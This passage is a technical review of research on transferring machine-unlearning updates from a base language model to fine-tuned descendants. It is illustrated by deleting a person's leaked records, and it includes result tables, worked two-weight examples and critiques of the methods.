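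| SatImp | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| UNDIAL | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Forget vector subtracted | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.98 on retained authors and 0.52 on utility, which covers real authors and world facts. Every transferred unlearning update severely lowered the retained-author score, and most severely lowered utility too. NPO's update from the pretrained model made the later model avoid the true answer more often than running NPO directly (76% against 66%), but it also halved the model's utility, and a model with that much damage gets many things wrong. None of the ten transferred updates scored above 0.00005 on TOFU's forget quality.

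This result seems to count against the whole proposal, but it is much weaker evidence than it appears because neither source model had been trained on the TOFU authors. In other respects the test fits the proposal well. The arithmetic is exactly θp + αu, the later model descends from both source models, and its immediate parent is about as close a relative as possible.

The unlearning methods had to remove knowledge that the base model had never learned, unlike in a real deletion. When asked about an invented geologist, the base model can only make up a plausible biography, and lowering the probability of the "true" answer probably lowers the probability of plausible biographies in general. Most of the resulting update would then be side effects, and adding it to a descendant would transfer them.

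The bottom row of the table fits this explanation. A forget vector comes from training on the data, so it benefits from a source that hasn't been trained on that data yet, while unlearning needs a source that has. The experiment used the right kind of source for MSA and the wrong kind for its competitors, so it can't show how an unlearning update from a base trained on the data would have performed. It does show that a transferred update can ruin a descendant even at the best available α, which is a good reason for holders to test before they deploy.

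### When the base has already seen the data

One experiment by Rezaei and colleagues comes much closer to the woman's case. They trained the small Llama model on TOFU's fictitious authors, then on about 20 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. If we treat the model after TOFU as the base, the model after C4 is its descendant, fine-tuned on unrelated data as if by a holder who never saw the forget set.

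They also built a true reference descendant by training a second model on only the retained authors and then on the same C4 text. The task was again to forget 20 authors.

| Model after C4 | Avoids the true answer (%) | Matches the reference (%) | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 48 | 24 | 0.55 | 0.0000000000009 |
| Vector from the pretrained model | 79 | 39 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
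| Vector from the instruction-tuned model | 83 | 45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Vector from the model after TOFU | 73 | 37 | 0.57 | 0.000000001 |
| Reference descendant | 83 | 98 | 0.55 | 1 |

Much of the forgetting had already happened during the C4 training. Before that training, the model avoided the true answer only 5% of the time. The model also forgot authors it was meant to keep, and its score on them fell from 0.98 to 0.66. A descendant may therefore have less left to remove than its base, at least when the base learned the data shortly before the fine-tuning began.

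The vector from the model after TOFU is the one a developer would get by following the forget-vector recipe on an exposed base. It closed most of the gap to the reference on avoiding true answers, and did not harm utility or performance on the retained authors. But it failed completely on forget quality, while vectors from the two older, unexposed models came close enough to the reference that the test could not distinguish them from it with any confidence. The reference's 98% in the second column is not a major concern, because the reference is being compared with its own answers. A second model retrained from a different random seed would presumably produce different made-up answers.

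This experiment is the most direct evidence available on deletion from a language model's descendant by weight arithmetic, but it covers only one small model and one kind of further training. Rezaei and colleagues transferred only forget vectors. They would have tested the original proposal under fair conditions if they had also run NPO or RMU on the model after TOFU training and added the resulting update to the model after C4 training.

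A further experiment exposed the model to TOFU, then C4, then TOFU again. Vectors from the checkpoint before the first TOFU exposure had forget qualities of 0.37 and 0.64. The best forget quality for vectors from the three later checkpoints was 0.00002, from the checkpoint after C4, when some of the TOFU knowledge had faded.

### What a provider could do with this

To use MSA, a provider needs a checkpoint from before the model was first trained on the unwanted data. If that data arrived late, in fine-tuning or a last round of training on new documents, such a checkpoint usually exists because it is the previous release. The provider can compute v once from that checkpoint and send it to every holder, who can subtract it without needing an earlier checkpoint of their own. The amount of computation grows with the size of the forget set, not the training data.

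The woman's records are harder to remove because they were in the pretraining text. Copies of leaked files spread, and if several appeared at different times in the training run, the last clean checkpoint could be very old. In the OLMo series, a vector from too early in training begins to damage what the model should keep. The provider therefore needs a checkpoint from before the records appeared that is still recent enough to resemble the final model, and for some data there may be none. Rezaei and colleagues removed only data they had added after pretraining, so whether MSA can delete something from the original pretraining mix remains untested.

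The paper recommends that developers keep an index of when a model encounters each piece of training data. Without one, a provider with many checkpoints can't tell which of them were trained on the data to be unlearned.

If there is no clean checkpoint, the provider has to work from the exposed base. It could compute an ordinary unlearning update there, since the exposed base has learned the data to be removed. Or it could use Tang and colleagues' method, which estimates the forget component from a model that has already trained on the data. Neither approach has had a fair transfer test against a reference descendant.

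MSA also creates a new privacy problem. Adding v back to the checkpoint it came from produces a model freshly trained on the forget set. If that checkpoint is public, as OLMo's are, sending v to every holder effectively gives them a model trained on the woman's records.

### What the theory guarantees

The experiments don't show why subtraction works on some tasks and hurts others. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions for success in a simplified setting: a transformer with only one layer and one attention head, whose weights start out random and close to zero.

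Each task is a yes-or-no question about a string of tokens. Each has its own pattern that counts towards "yes", while the opposite pattern counts towards "no", and the answer is whichever appears more often. All other tokens are irrelevant. The correlation ρ between two tasks is the inner product of their patterns, so it is 1 when the patterns are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Training must use large enough batches and run long enough to reduce the error to a small number ε.

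Write Δ1 for the task vector of the task to keep and Δ2 for that of the task to forget. The theorem concerns a model with weights

start + Δ1 + λΔ2

Forgetting succeeds if the error on the second task stays above a fixed level while the error on the first stays small, at most of order ε + |λ|b, where b is a small constant.

This isn't quite the deletion problem, because at λ = 0 the model has never trained on the second task and has nothing to forget. To apply the result to a model that did learn both tasks, we can assume that its weights are start + Δ1 + Δ2. This is a reasonable idealisation, though joint training won't produce exactly this sum. Subtracting αΔ2 then leaves λ = 1 − α, and the conditions translate as follows, where c and k are positive constants.

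| Tasks | Condition on λ | Same condition on α |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | λ ≤ 0 | α ≥ 1 |
| Opposed (ρ < 0) | from −k/ρ² to just below 0 | from just above 1 to 1 + k/ρ² |
| Aligned (0 < ρ < 1 − c) | from 0 to c/2 | from 1 − c/2 to 1 |

For unrelated tasks, the provider can subtract the whole vector or somewhat more, though the bound on the retained task's error grows as more is subtracted. For aligned tasks, the provider can subtract the whole vector or somewhat less, and this range narrows as ρ rises. When the two tasks are nearly identical, the theorem guarantees nothing, because what the model learned from one task also helps it solve the other.

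That last case isn't necessarily a failure when judged against the reference descendant. Li and colleagues illustrate it with coloured digits, where a model trained only on the first task scored 90.5% on an aligned second task. They count this as poor unlearning, but the model had never trained on the second task's data, so perfect deletion would also leave accuracy at 90.5%. When the tasks were opposed, their best setting reduced accuracy to 5.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

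Their language experiment is closer to the practical problem because it moves a vector between models. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. Separately, they fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on only the first Harry Potter book to get a forget vector, which they subtracted from the model trained on all three books. They computed the vector from a checkpoint that had not already been fine-tuned on the forget set, which is what MSA recommends.

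At α = 1, the model's text overlapped 37% less with the first Harry Potter book, 35% less with the second and 15% less with Austen. Li and colleagues estimated the correlations between books by comparing the outputs of models fine-tuned on each one, and got 0.50 between the two Harry Potter books and 0.24 between the first and Austen. As the theory predicts, overlap fell more for the book that was more correlated with the first. The order was the same in a seven-billion-parameter model, where overlap scores fell from 0.257 to 0.114 on the first book, from 0.269 to 0.156 on the second and from 0.194 to 0.154 on Austen.

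Nobody can tell how much of the loss on the second book was legitimate without a model fine-tuned on only the other two books. Some of it may have been, since a reader who skipped the first volume would find the second harder. The loss on Austen is harder to justify. Of the woman's holders, the hospital should expect the most trouble, because its discharge letters are much closer to her medical records than the game studio's dialogue is.

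### Tests on other people's fine-tunes

In every experiment so far, the same researchers made both the source model and the model that received the update. This is also true of McKinney and colleagues' test, which added unlearning updates to fine-tuned copies of the chat model Zephyr-7B-β. Their method, K-FADE, looks for the weight change that most suppresses the forget text for a given amount of change in the model's outputs on retain text. They compared it with RMU and with ELM, which steers the model towards harmless, coherent answers on the forgotten subject.

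On the original model, all three methods cut accuracy on the dangerous biology questions from 64% to about 30%. The fine-tuning was light, at 200 steps of eight examples each, and used Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or, in the hardest case, part of the forget set. Adding the update afterwards lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions again, even for models that had just trained on the forget set. K-FADE's update transferred better than the other two.

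This result is more encouraging for unlearning updates than the one in the appendix of Rezaei and colleagues, possibly because Zephyr had actually learned the material that unlearning was meant to remove. But the paper is unclear about where the fine-tuned models came from. Its method section describes fine-tuning the base model, while its results describe fine-tuning models that had already gone through unlearning and then applying the update again. If so, the final weights contain 2u, and success with two copies of the update is weaker evidence that one copy would work on a descendant that had never received any. The transfer results also cover only the dangerous questions, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models kept their other abilities.

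Researchers have transferred updates between released models to add skills. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, took the difference between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base and its instruction-tuned version and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. The result reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's performance. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, did the same with eight-billion-parameter models and gained 10.7 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Weight changes can therefore be useful on checkpoints other than the one that produced them. But unlearning has a stricter requirement than adding a skill, because the resulting model has to match what it would have been without the data.

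Nobody seems to have published a test of a transferred unlearning update on language models that independent holders fine-tuned for their own purposes. A full deletion test would take a lot of compute, because it needs a reference descendant for every holder. For a suppression test, which would take much less, somebody could compute one update on a popular open model, add it to a few dozen public fine-tunes of that model, and measure both the unwanted knowledge and the skill each holder trained for.

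## Why can the update damage what the descendant learned for itself?

Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model what it can't already do. If the base learned something useful from the forget set, the hospital's fine-tuning would have done little to teach it again. Removing that knowledge from the hospital's model therefore takes away something the hospital's own data would have taught it if fine-tuning had started from a base trained without the forget set.

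### The error that copying adds

Copying an update to a descendant adds an error of its own, separate from any error in the unlearning on the base. If that unlearning is perfect and α is 1, it is the only error left:

θref − (θp + u) = Δr − Δp

Fine-tuning changed the original base θ0 by Δp, and it would have changed the cleaned base θ0 + u by Δr. Transfer is exact when Δr equals Δp.

For a single step of gradient descent, we can estimate how large the error is. The step changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the holder's loss. Therefore

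Δr − Δp = −η[∇L(θ0 + u) − ∇L(θ0)] ≈ −ηHu

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the holder's loss, usually called its curvature, and it measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The approximation holds when u is small. The error is then small if the holder's loss is nearly flat in the directions u moves the weights, and large if it curves sharply.

### A model with two weights

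A linear model with two weights shows the effect exactly. It multiplies each weight by the matching input number and adds the results. The base is θ0 = (2, 1) and the exact unlearning update is u = (−2, 0), so the cleaned base is (0, 1).

The holder fine-tunes on one example, with input (0.6, 0.8) and target 2, by taking one gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error. This adds 0.5 × (target − answer) × input to the weights.

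The original base outputs 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is already correct, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The cleaned base outputs 0.8, which is 1.2 too low, so the same fine-tuning step would add 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) to its weights.

| Model | Weights | Answer (target 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Descendant before the update | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Descendant after adding u | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Reference descendant | (0.36, 1.48) | 1.4 |

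The update lowers the answer by 1.2. Half of that drop is a legitimate effect of deletion, because the reference also falls short by 0.6. The other half is damage from copying the update. The descendant had relied on what u removed, and nobody could have seen this from Δp, which is zero.

Longer fine-tuning makes the damage worse. The original base still has nothing to learn, but each further step from the cleaned base halves the remaining error. After many steps, the reference approaches (0.72, 1.96) and its output approaches 2, while the updated descendant's output stays at 0.8.

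If the input is instead (0, 1) and the target is still 2, the first weight has no effect on the output. Both bases therefore output 1 and take the same step, (0, 0.5). The updated descendant and the reference are both (0, 1.5), so the error is zero.

In this model, transfer is exact whenever u leaves the base's answers on the holder's data unchanged. The hospital could therefore do a quick check by running the original base and the cleaned base on some of its discharge letters and comparing their predictions. If the predictions differ a lot, the hospital's fine-tuning probably relied on something the update removes. Similar predictions would be reassuring but not conclusive, since two deep networks can give the same answers and still learn differently from the next example.

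### Opposite signs and shared weights

Research on merging also attributes lost skills to interference between changes to the same weight. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two kinds of interference. If a weight matters a great deal to one model and hardly at all to the others, averaging dilutes the important change with the unimportant ones. Changes also partly cancel when two models have moved the same weight in opposite directions.

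Much of what fine-tuning changes is dispensable. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each of eleven fine-tuned models and reset the rest, average performance barely changed. Performance fell steadily as they reversed the signs of more of the largest 20% or 30% of changes, while reversing the others had little effect. The main concern for a holder is therefore conflicts in the weights that its own fine-tuning changed most.

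TIES-merging drops the smallest changes. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative changes, and averages only the changes with the larger total. On the eleven tasks, the merged model scored 66.4, compared with 63.9 for a model made by adding the task vectors. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the score rose to 72.0, which closed most of the gap to that model's own score of 73.1.

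These experiments add skills, so they are only indirect evidence about forgetting, and the two-weight model shows why the analysis doesn't carry over neatly. Fine-tuning there changed no weights, so there was no sign conflict, but the update still did damage. A sign conflict can also occur without damage. With the same base, u = (−1, 1), input (1, 1) and target 3.6, fine-tuning adds 0.3 to both weights, which conflicts with u in the first weight. But the base answers 3 both before and after the update, so fine-tuning makes the same change in either case and transfer is exact.

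Conflicts are also common. Yadav and colleagues found them even when merging only two models, and between models from the Hugging Face Hub fine-tuned for the same task. When they merged ten such models and trimmed very little, almost 80% of the weights had a conflict. They suspect that networks have so many spare weights that separate training runs can reach the same result by moving the same weights in different directions. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the signs of the changes in its specialist models agreed only as often as expected by chance. About half of the weights that survived trimming in both models were in conflict, and choosing the larger change was then essentially arbitrary. If u and the hospital's changes are similarly unrelated, about half of their shared weights will conflict whether or not the update does any harm.

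Keeping whichever change is larger would also be a poor way to apply a deletion, because wherever the hospital's change was larger, the hospital would discard part of the update and might keep some of the woman's data. Voting works badly even among forget vectors for the same data. When Kim and colleagues combined theirs with TIES-Merging, accuracy on the target tasks fell only to 26.2%, so the combined vector forgot less than the best single one.

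Kim and colleagues' method, NegMerge, may be more useful to holders because its vector disturbs other skills less. They tested this by adding their vector for car models to the base instead of subtracting it. Accuracy on everyday photographs, a proxy for the base's existing skills, fell from 66.7% to 61.7%. The best single vector taught the model about cars equally well but lowered that accuracy to 52.7%. Nobody fine-tuned the model on the photographs, so this is still not a test on a descendant.

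Interference may also do less permanent harm than the scores suggest. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of merging methods, cites research supporting the view that merging only hides what the separate models knew, rather than destroying it. If so, the hospital might recover the lost skill with a small correction. But an update that only interferes with the woman's records might also hide them rather than erase them.

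### A separate factor for each weight

A smaller α protects the hospital's skill but weakens the forgetting everywhere. Per-parameter task arithmetic (PerTA), which Cai and colleagues propose in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, replaces α with a separate factor for each weight:

new weights = θp − w ⊙ v

Here v is the forget vector and w holds one factor between 0 and 1 for each weight. To calculate it, the developer takes the gradient of the loss on the forget set, gf, and on the retain set, gr. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the loss. In the simpler version, the factor is

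w = |gf| / (|gf| + |gr|)

A second version squares both gradients, which pushes the factors towards 0 or 1. If a weight has a gradient of 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, its factor is 0.75 in the first version and 0.9 in the second. If the two gradients are equal, the factor is 0.5 in both.

Cai and colleagues compute v on the original model and subtract it from a model fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors. This transfers the vector from a base to a descendant, but the evidence is indirect because, as usual with TOFU, the descendant itself was fine-tuned on the forget set. The retained authors correspond to the hospital's letters. In one test, most of the 30 largest entries of the subtracted vector changed the weights in a direction that made the model worse on the retained authors.

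The table shows their results for making a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 authors. It gives forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so 0 is ideal and −2 means 0.01. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word, given its beginning.

| Model | Forget quality (log) | Utility | Extraction: forgotten authors | Extraction: retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
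| Before unlearning | −21.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Whole vector subtracted | −12.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Half of the vector subtracted | −2.8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| PerTA, plain gradients | −1.1 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −1.7 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

PerTA is much better than subtracting the whole vector, but halving the vector by setting α to 0.5 gives most of that improvement and preserves slightly more of the model's knowledge of the retained authors. PerTA does come closer to the retrained model on the forgotten authors. Cai and colleagues also found the results very sensitive to α, and PerTA saves the holder from having to search for the right value.

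Even with PerTA, the model loses more than half of its extraction strength on the retained authors. Larger models lose less but also forget less. When PerTA with plain gradients was used to make an eight-billion-parameter model forget ten authors, extraction strength on the retained authors was 0.88, compared with 0.99 after retraining. On the forgotten authors, extraction strength was 0.16, about twice the retrained model's 0.07, and the logarithm of forget quality was −4.5.

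The gain was larger on the news articles in MUSE. After subtracting the whole vector, the model scored 2.3 out of 100 on knowledge of the retained news, compared with 56.0 for the retrained model. PerTA scored 41.6 with plain gradients and 46.4 with squared ones. On the forgotten news, both versions scored about 39, somewhat above the retrained model's 32.8. Cai and colleagues don't report results for subtracting half of the vector on this benchmark.

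For a real descendant, gr should come from the holder's data, which the developer doesn't have. The developer could send |gf| along with the forget vector, and the hospital could compute |gr| from its own letters. Two of the paper's findings make this look feasible. Computing gradients from a fifth of the examples gave nearly the same results as using all of them, and it made little difference whether the gradients came from the original model or the fine-tuned one. But nobody has tested splitting the computation this way, and the gradients might reveal something about the woman's records.

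PerTA also gives the holder no protection in the two-weight model. The original base already answers the holder's example correctly, so its gradient on that example is zero, and any weight with a non-zero gradient on the forget set gets a factor of 1. Gradients identify the weights that training on the holder's data would change, but not those whose current values the correct answers already depend on. Few gradients in a real model are exactly zero, so the problem may be milder in practice. Curvature can detect this dependence even when the gradient is zero, because it measures how the loss would respond if the weight changed.

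### Letting the holder repair its own model

Because the damage depends on the holder's data, the holder is in the best position to repair it. In the two-weight model, the repair is easy. After adding u, the holder repeats its fine-tuning step from (0, 1) and arrives exactly at the reference, (0.36, 1.48). For a large model, further training takes more compute, and a developer can't easily verify that the holder did it properly.

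Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi (2025), in *Poster*, warned that applying a provider's unlearning update directly could severely degrade personalised models. They didn't measure the damage from adding such an update. They proposed a different operation, which the developer begins and the model's holder finishes. ZK-APEX is a fuller version of that operation.

In ZK-APEX, the developer looks for weights in the base that matter most to the forget set. For each weight θi it estimates how much the loss on the forget set would rise if somebody set that weight to zero:

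Si = −gi θi + ½ hi θi²

where gi is the gradient of that loss and hi its curvature for that one weight. The developer picks the weights with the highest scores and publishes a mask, which is simply a list of their positions. Ideally it would compute the scores on the hospital's model, but the developer doesn't have that model and the hospital doesn't have the forget set. Maheri and colleagues argue that scores from the base are close enough when fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little.

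The hospital sets the listed weights to zero and adjusts the others to compensate. It looks for the total change δ that minimises

½ δᵀCδ

while keeping every listed weight at zero. C is an estimate of the curvature of the hospital's own loss, plus a small constant on the diagonal for stability, so the formula approximates how much worse the change would make the model on the hospital's letters. The method, called Optimal Brain Surgeon, comes from research on shrinking networks, where engineers also want to delete weights without losing accuracy. The solution takes a single calculation, with no further training. The hospital can estimate C from about 1,000 examples, and it never sees the forget set. To keep the calculation manageable, Maheri and colleagues split C into blocks and ignore the curvature between them.

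The two-weight model happens to suit this method because u sets the first weight to zero. Ignoring the stabilising constant, the holder's curvature is 0.64 for the second weight and 0.48 for the pair. The best compensation therefore raises the second weight by (0.48/0.64) × 2 = 1.5. The resulting weights, (0, 2.5), restore the holder's correct output of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 without using the first weight. But they differ from the reference's weights, and on the input (1, 0) the repaired model outputs 0, whereas the reference outputs 0.36.

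A mask does more damage than an added update in one respect, because it also erases the descendant's own change to each weight it removes. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the hospital's model, adding −0.50 leaves the hospital's change of 0.03, whereas the mask sets the weight to zero.

Maheri and colleagues tested the method on their image classifier fine-tuned on sketches. The mask covered 4% of the weights in the classifier's feed-forward layers. They compared the method with one pass each of gradient ascent and SCRUB, which alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set.

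| Image classifier | Forget set (%) | Holder's sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5 | 81.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 50.2 | 72.6 |
| SCRUB | 53.3 | 79.6 |
| Mask only | 50.2 | 74.3 |
| Mask and compensation | 50.2 | 80.9 |
| Reference descendant | 50.1 | 81.0 |

The mask alone lowered the accuracy of the holder's model by 6.7 points (the paper's text gives about 3.4%, which doesn't match its own results). Compensation recovered nearly all of that loss without restoring any accuracy on the forget set. This is direct evidence that a developer and a holder can together bring a descendant close to its reference, at least in accuracy. Matching predictions would be stronger evidence, because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

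The earlier poster reported a smaller test of the same idea, in which a classifier fine-tuned on classes such as fish had to forget birds. The mask lowered the holder's accuracy from 71.5% to 69.4%, and compensation raised it to 70.9%. Accuracy on birds fell from 93.7% to 60.5% with the mask and to 59.5% after compensation. The test had no reference descendant, so it can't show whether 59.5% was too high or too low.

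The main results mostly held up in other variations of the experiment. When the holder fine-tuned only small added modules and left the rest of the classifier frozen, the mask lowered accuracy on sketches from 82.5% to 77.9%. Compensation raised it to 81.4%, compared with 82.3% for the reference, while accuracy on the forget set matched the reference at 54.7%. The method also came within half a percent of the reference when all the forgotten images belonged to one class or to eight, though Maheri and colleagues retuned the compensation for these tests. As the forget set grew, forgetting stayed close to the reference until the set reached 20% of the training data. At that size the model forgot too little, probably because the mask still covered only 4% of the weights.

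The results were worse in the Rust experiment. Maheri and colleagues created its base model by fine-tuning the language model OPT-125M on Scala, C, C++ and Java. Lower perplexity is better.

| OPT-125M | Forgotten Scala: accuracy (%) | Forgotten Scala: perplexity | Holder's Rust: accuracy (%) | Holder's Rust: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.3 | 6.89 | 77.4 | 3.16 |
| Mask only | 61.9 | 10.85 | 71.6 | 3.44 |
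| Mask and compensation | 61.8 | 10.62 | 75.6 | 3.20 |
| Reference descendant | 61.5 | 10.53 | 77.3 | 3.28 |

Compensation recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost on Rust, leaving the model 1.7 points below the reference. However, its perplexity on Rust was slightly lower (better) than the reference's. On the forgotten code, the repaired model was close to the reference by both measures.

At 125 million parameters, this language model is tiny by current standards; an eight-billion-parameter model is 64 times larger. The forget set also came from the data used to fine-tune OPT into the base, whereas the woman's records were in the pretraining text of a much larger model.

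In principle, compensation could rebuild the knowledge that the mask removed, since it adjusts weights that may also affect the forget set. Maheri and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the forgetting it can undo. The limit is low if the weights outside the mask have little effect on the forget set, both alone and in combination with the masked ones. They assume this is usually true, but that assumption becomes less plausible as the holder's data grows more similar to the forget set. They suggest restricting the compensation to directions that don't affect the forget set, and leave open whether anything short of retraining would work when the two datasets overlap heavily. The hospital's data may overlap this heavily, since its letters resemble the woman's records.

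The same repair should be possible after an ordinary update. The hospital would hold the weights changed by u at their new values and adjust the rest to keep its own loss low. This requires an update that leaves most weights unchanged, such as one built from a NegMerge vector, because an update to every weight leaves none to adjust. None of these papers tries this. The hobbyist would struggle with any version of the repair, because estimating the curvature requires letters, contracts and dialogue that belong to other people.

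## How does the effect weaken as descendants drift from the base?

The developer chooses an unlearning update to suit the base model's weights. A hospital that fine-tunes the model for an afternoon barely changes those weights, while one that trains it for months on millions of letters may change them a lot. The more the weights change, the less reason there is to expect the update to work.

### Measuring drift

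The simplest measure of drift is the weight distance ‖θp − θ0‖, which is the length of the hospital's change Δp. The hospital squares the change in every weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The result means little unless it is compared with something, such as the length of u.

Researchers usually measure how closely two updates align by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Ideally the hospital would compare u with the update it would get by running unlearning on its own model, but transfer is meant to avoid computing that update.

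In a third test, the hospital mixes the two models' weights in various proportions, (1 − t)θ0 + tθp for t between 0 and 1, and measures the loss of each mixture on general text. If the loss stays low along this whole straight line, the two models are linearly connected. If it rises sharply in the middle, the same weight probably has different functions in the two models, and applying u is likely to change the wrong things.

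### Why an update chosen on the base loses accuracy

Let F be the loss on the forget set. On the base, the update raises it by F(θ0 + u) − F(θ0), and on the descendant by F(θp + u) − F(θp). Expanding both around θ0 gives the difference between the two:

[F(θp + u) − F(θp)] − [F(θ0 + u) − F(θ0)] ≈ uᵀHΔp

Here H is the curvature of the forget-set loss at the base. The approximation drops higher-order terms, which matter more as u and Δp get longer. To this order, doubling the drift doubles the error, but only drift in certain directions contributes to it.

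A model with two weights shows how much the direction of drift matters. Suppose the forget-set loss is 2x², where x is how far the first weight has moved from its value in the base, and the second weight doesn't affect the loss. The update lowers the first weight by 0.5.

| Change from fine-tuning | Weight distance | Forget-set loss before u | Forget-set loss after u | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
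| None (the base) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second weight +3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First weight +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| First weight −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The descendant that drifted furthest keeps the full effect, while a drift of 0.1 in the wrong direction removes 40% of it. The same drift in the opposite direction makes the update too strong, which is also an error if the base update was right.

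A developer could compute Hu once, since it is roughly the forget-set gradient at θ0 + u minus the gradient at θ0. The hospital could then take the dot product of Hu and its own Δp to estimate how much its drift weakens the update's effect, without seeing the woman's records. This method is untested, and Hu might itself reveal something about the records.

Maheri and colleagues face the same problem in ZK-APEX, where the developer scores weights on the base for a mask that the hospital applies to its own model. They bound the error in the score Si of weight i:

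|Si(θp) − Si(θ0)| ≤ ai‖Δp‖ + terms of order ‖Δp‖²

Drift changes the forget-set gradient by about HΔp. It also changes the curvature, by an amount that depends on the loss's third derivatives, and may change the weight. The constant ai combines these effects, so it is larger for large weights and where the loss curves sharply.

The bound assumes that the forget-set loss has three continuous derivatives near θ0, and it is only useful when Δp is small. Maheri and colleagues expect Δp to be small for short fine-tunes and for low-rank adapters. But low rank doesn't make a change small, because multiplying an adapter by 100 doesn't change its rank. They also don't report values for ai, so the bound shows how the error grows but not how large it is. The bound doesn't cover forgetting itself either, since all the scores could shift while the same weights still ranked highest.

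Their main image experiment fine-tuned every weight rather than only an adapter, and accuracy on the forget set was still within 0.1 points of the reference descendant's. This is direct evidence that a mask chosen on the base can still work after full fine-tuning, but the experiment tested only one amount of drift.

### A long fine-tune and a separate training run

Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. But the new weights may be far from the original ones, and an update made for the original network would change the wrong units.

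Nothing in particular about fine-tuning would reorder a model's units, so even a long fine-tune usually keeps the base's arrangement. Two models trained from different random starting weights have no shared arrangement to keep. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, trained two such image classifiers on the same photographs and measured the loss of models interpolated between their weights. Reordering one classifier's units to match the other's lowered the loss of the interpolated models.

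Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, found another sign of separate training when they fed the same images to two CLIP models with the same design but different training data. Images with similar internal activations in one model tended to have similar activations in the other, yet the cosine between the two models' raw activations was extremely low. The models had organised the images in much the same way but in different coordinates.

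A hospital could run this comparison between the base and its own model using any text. If the raw activations still match, the expansion above is a reasonable guide. If only their overall arrangement matches, someone would have to translate u before adding it.

### Moving skills between versions

Most evidence on how transfer changes with distance is indirect, because it comes from updates that add skills. Lin and colleagues, whose transfer between Llama versions improved science scores, also tested other abilities by adding the fine-tuning change from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 to the Llama 3.1 base. Accuracy at following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's 80.5%. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose only from 19.3% to 29.9%, compared with the official model's 50.3%, but there was little more to transfer because the Llama 3.0 instruct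 model itself scored just 28.8%.

Their test on languages had a similar limit. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama 3.1's accuracy on Turkish questions rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The same procedure for Sinhala lowered accuracy slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%. Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

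The clearest failures came from transfers between five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Three are from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and two are from a second stage with more scientific and mathematical text. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each resulting change to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

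| Source of the fine-tuning change | Added to checkpoint 3 (%) | Added to checkpoint 4 (%) | Added to checkpoint 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change added | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 60.4 (its own) | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 22.6 | 75.7 (its own) | 77.1 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 24.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 (its own) |

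The effect weakens unevenly. On checkpoint 5, the update taken from checkpoint 4 works slightly better than fine-tuning directly, and the update from checkpoint 3 gives about half the benefit. The update from checkpoint 2 destroys most of the model's mathematical ability, and going back further to checkpoint 1 makes little difference.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, but they inferred this from the pattern of successes and failures and did not measure the loss along the lines between models. The checkpoints in the table also differ in mathematical ability as well as distance. The later ones had learned much more mathematics, so a change that taught a weak model may have overwritten something better in a strong one.

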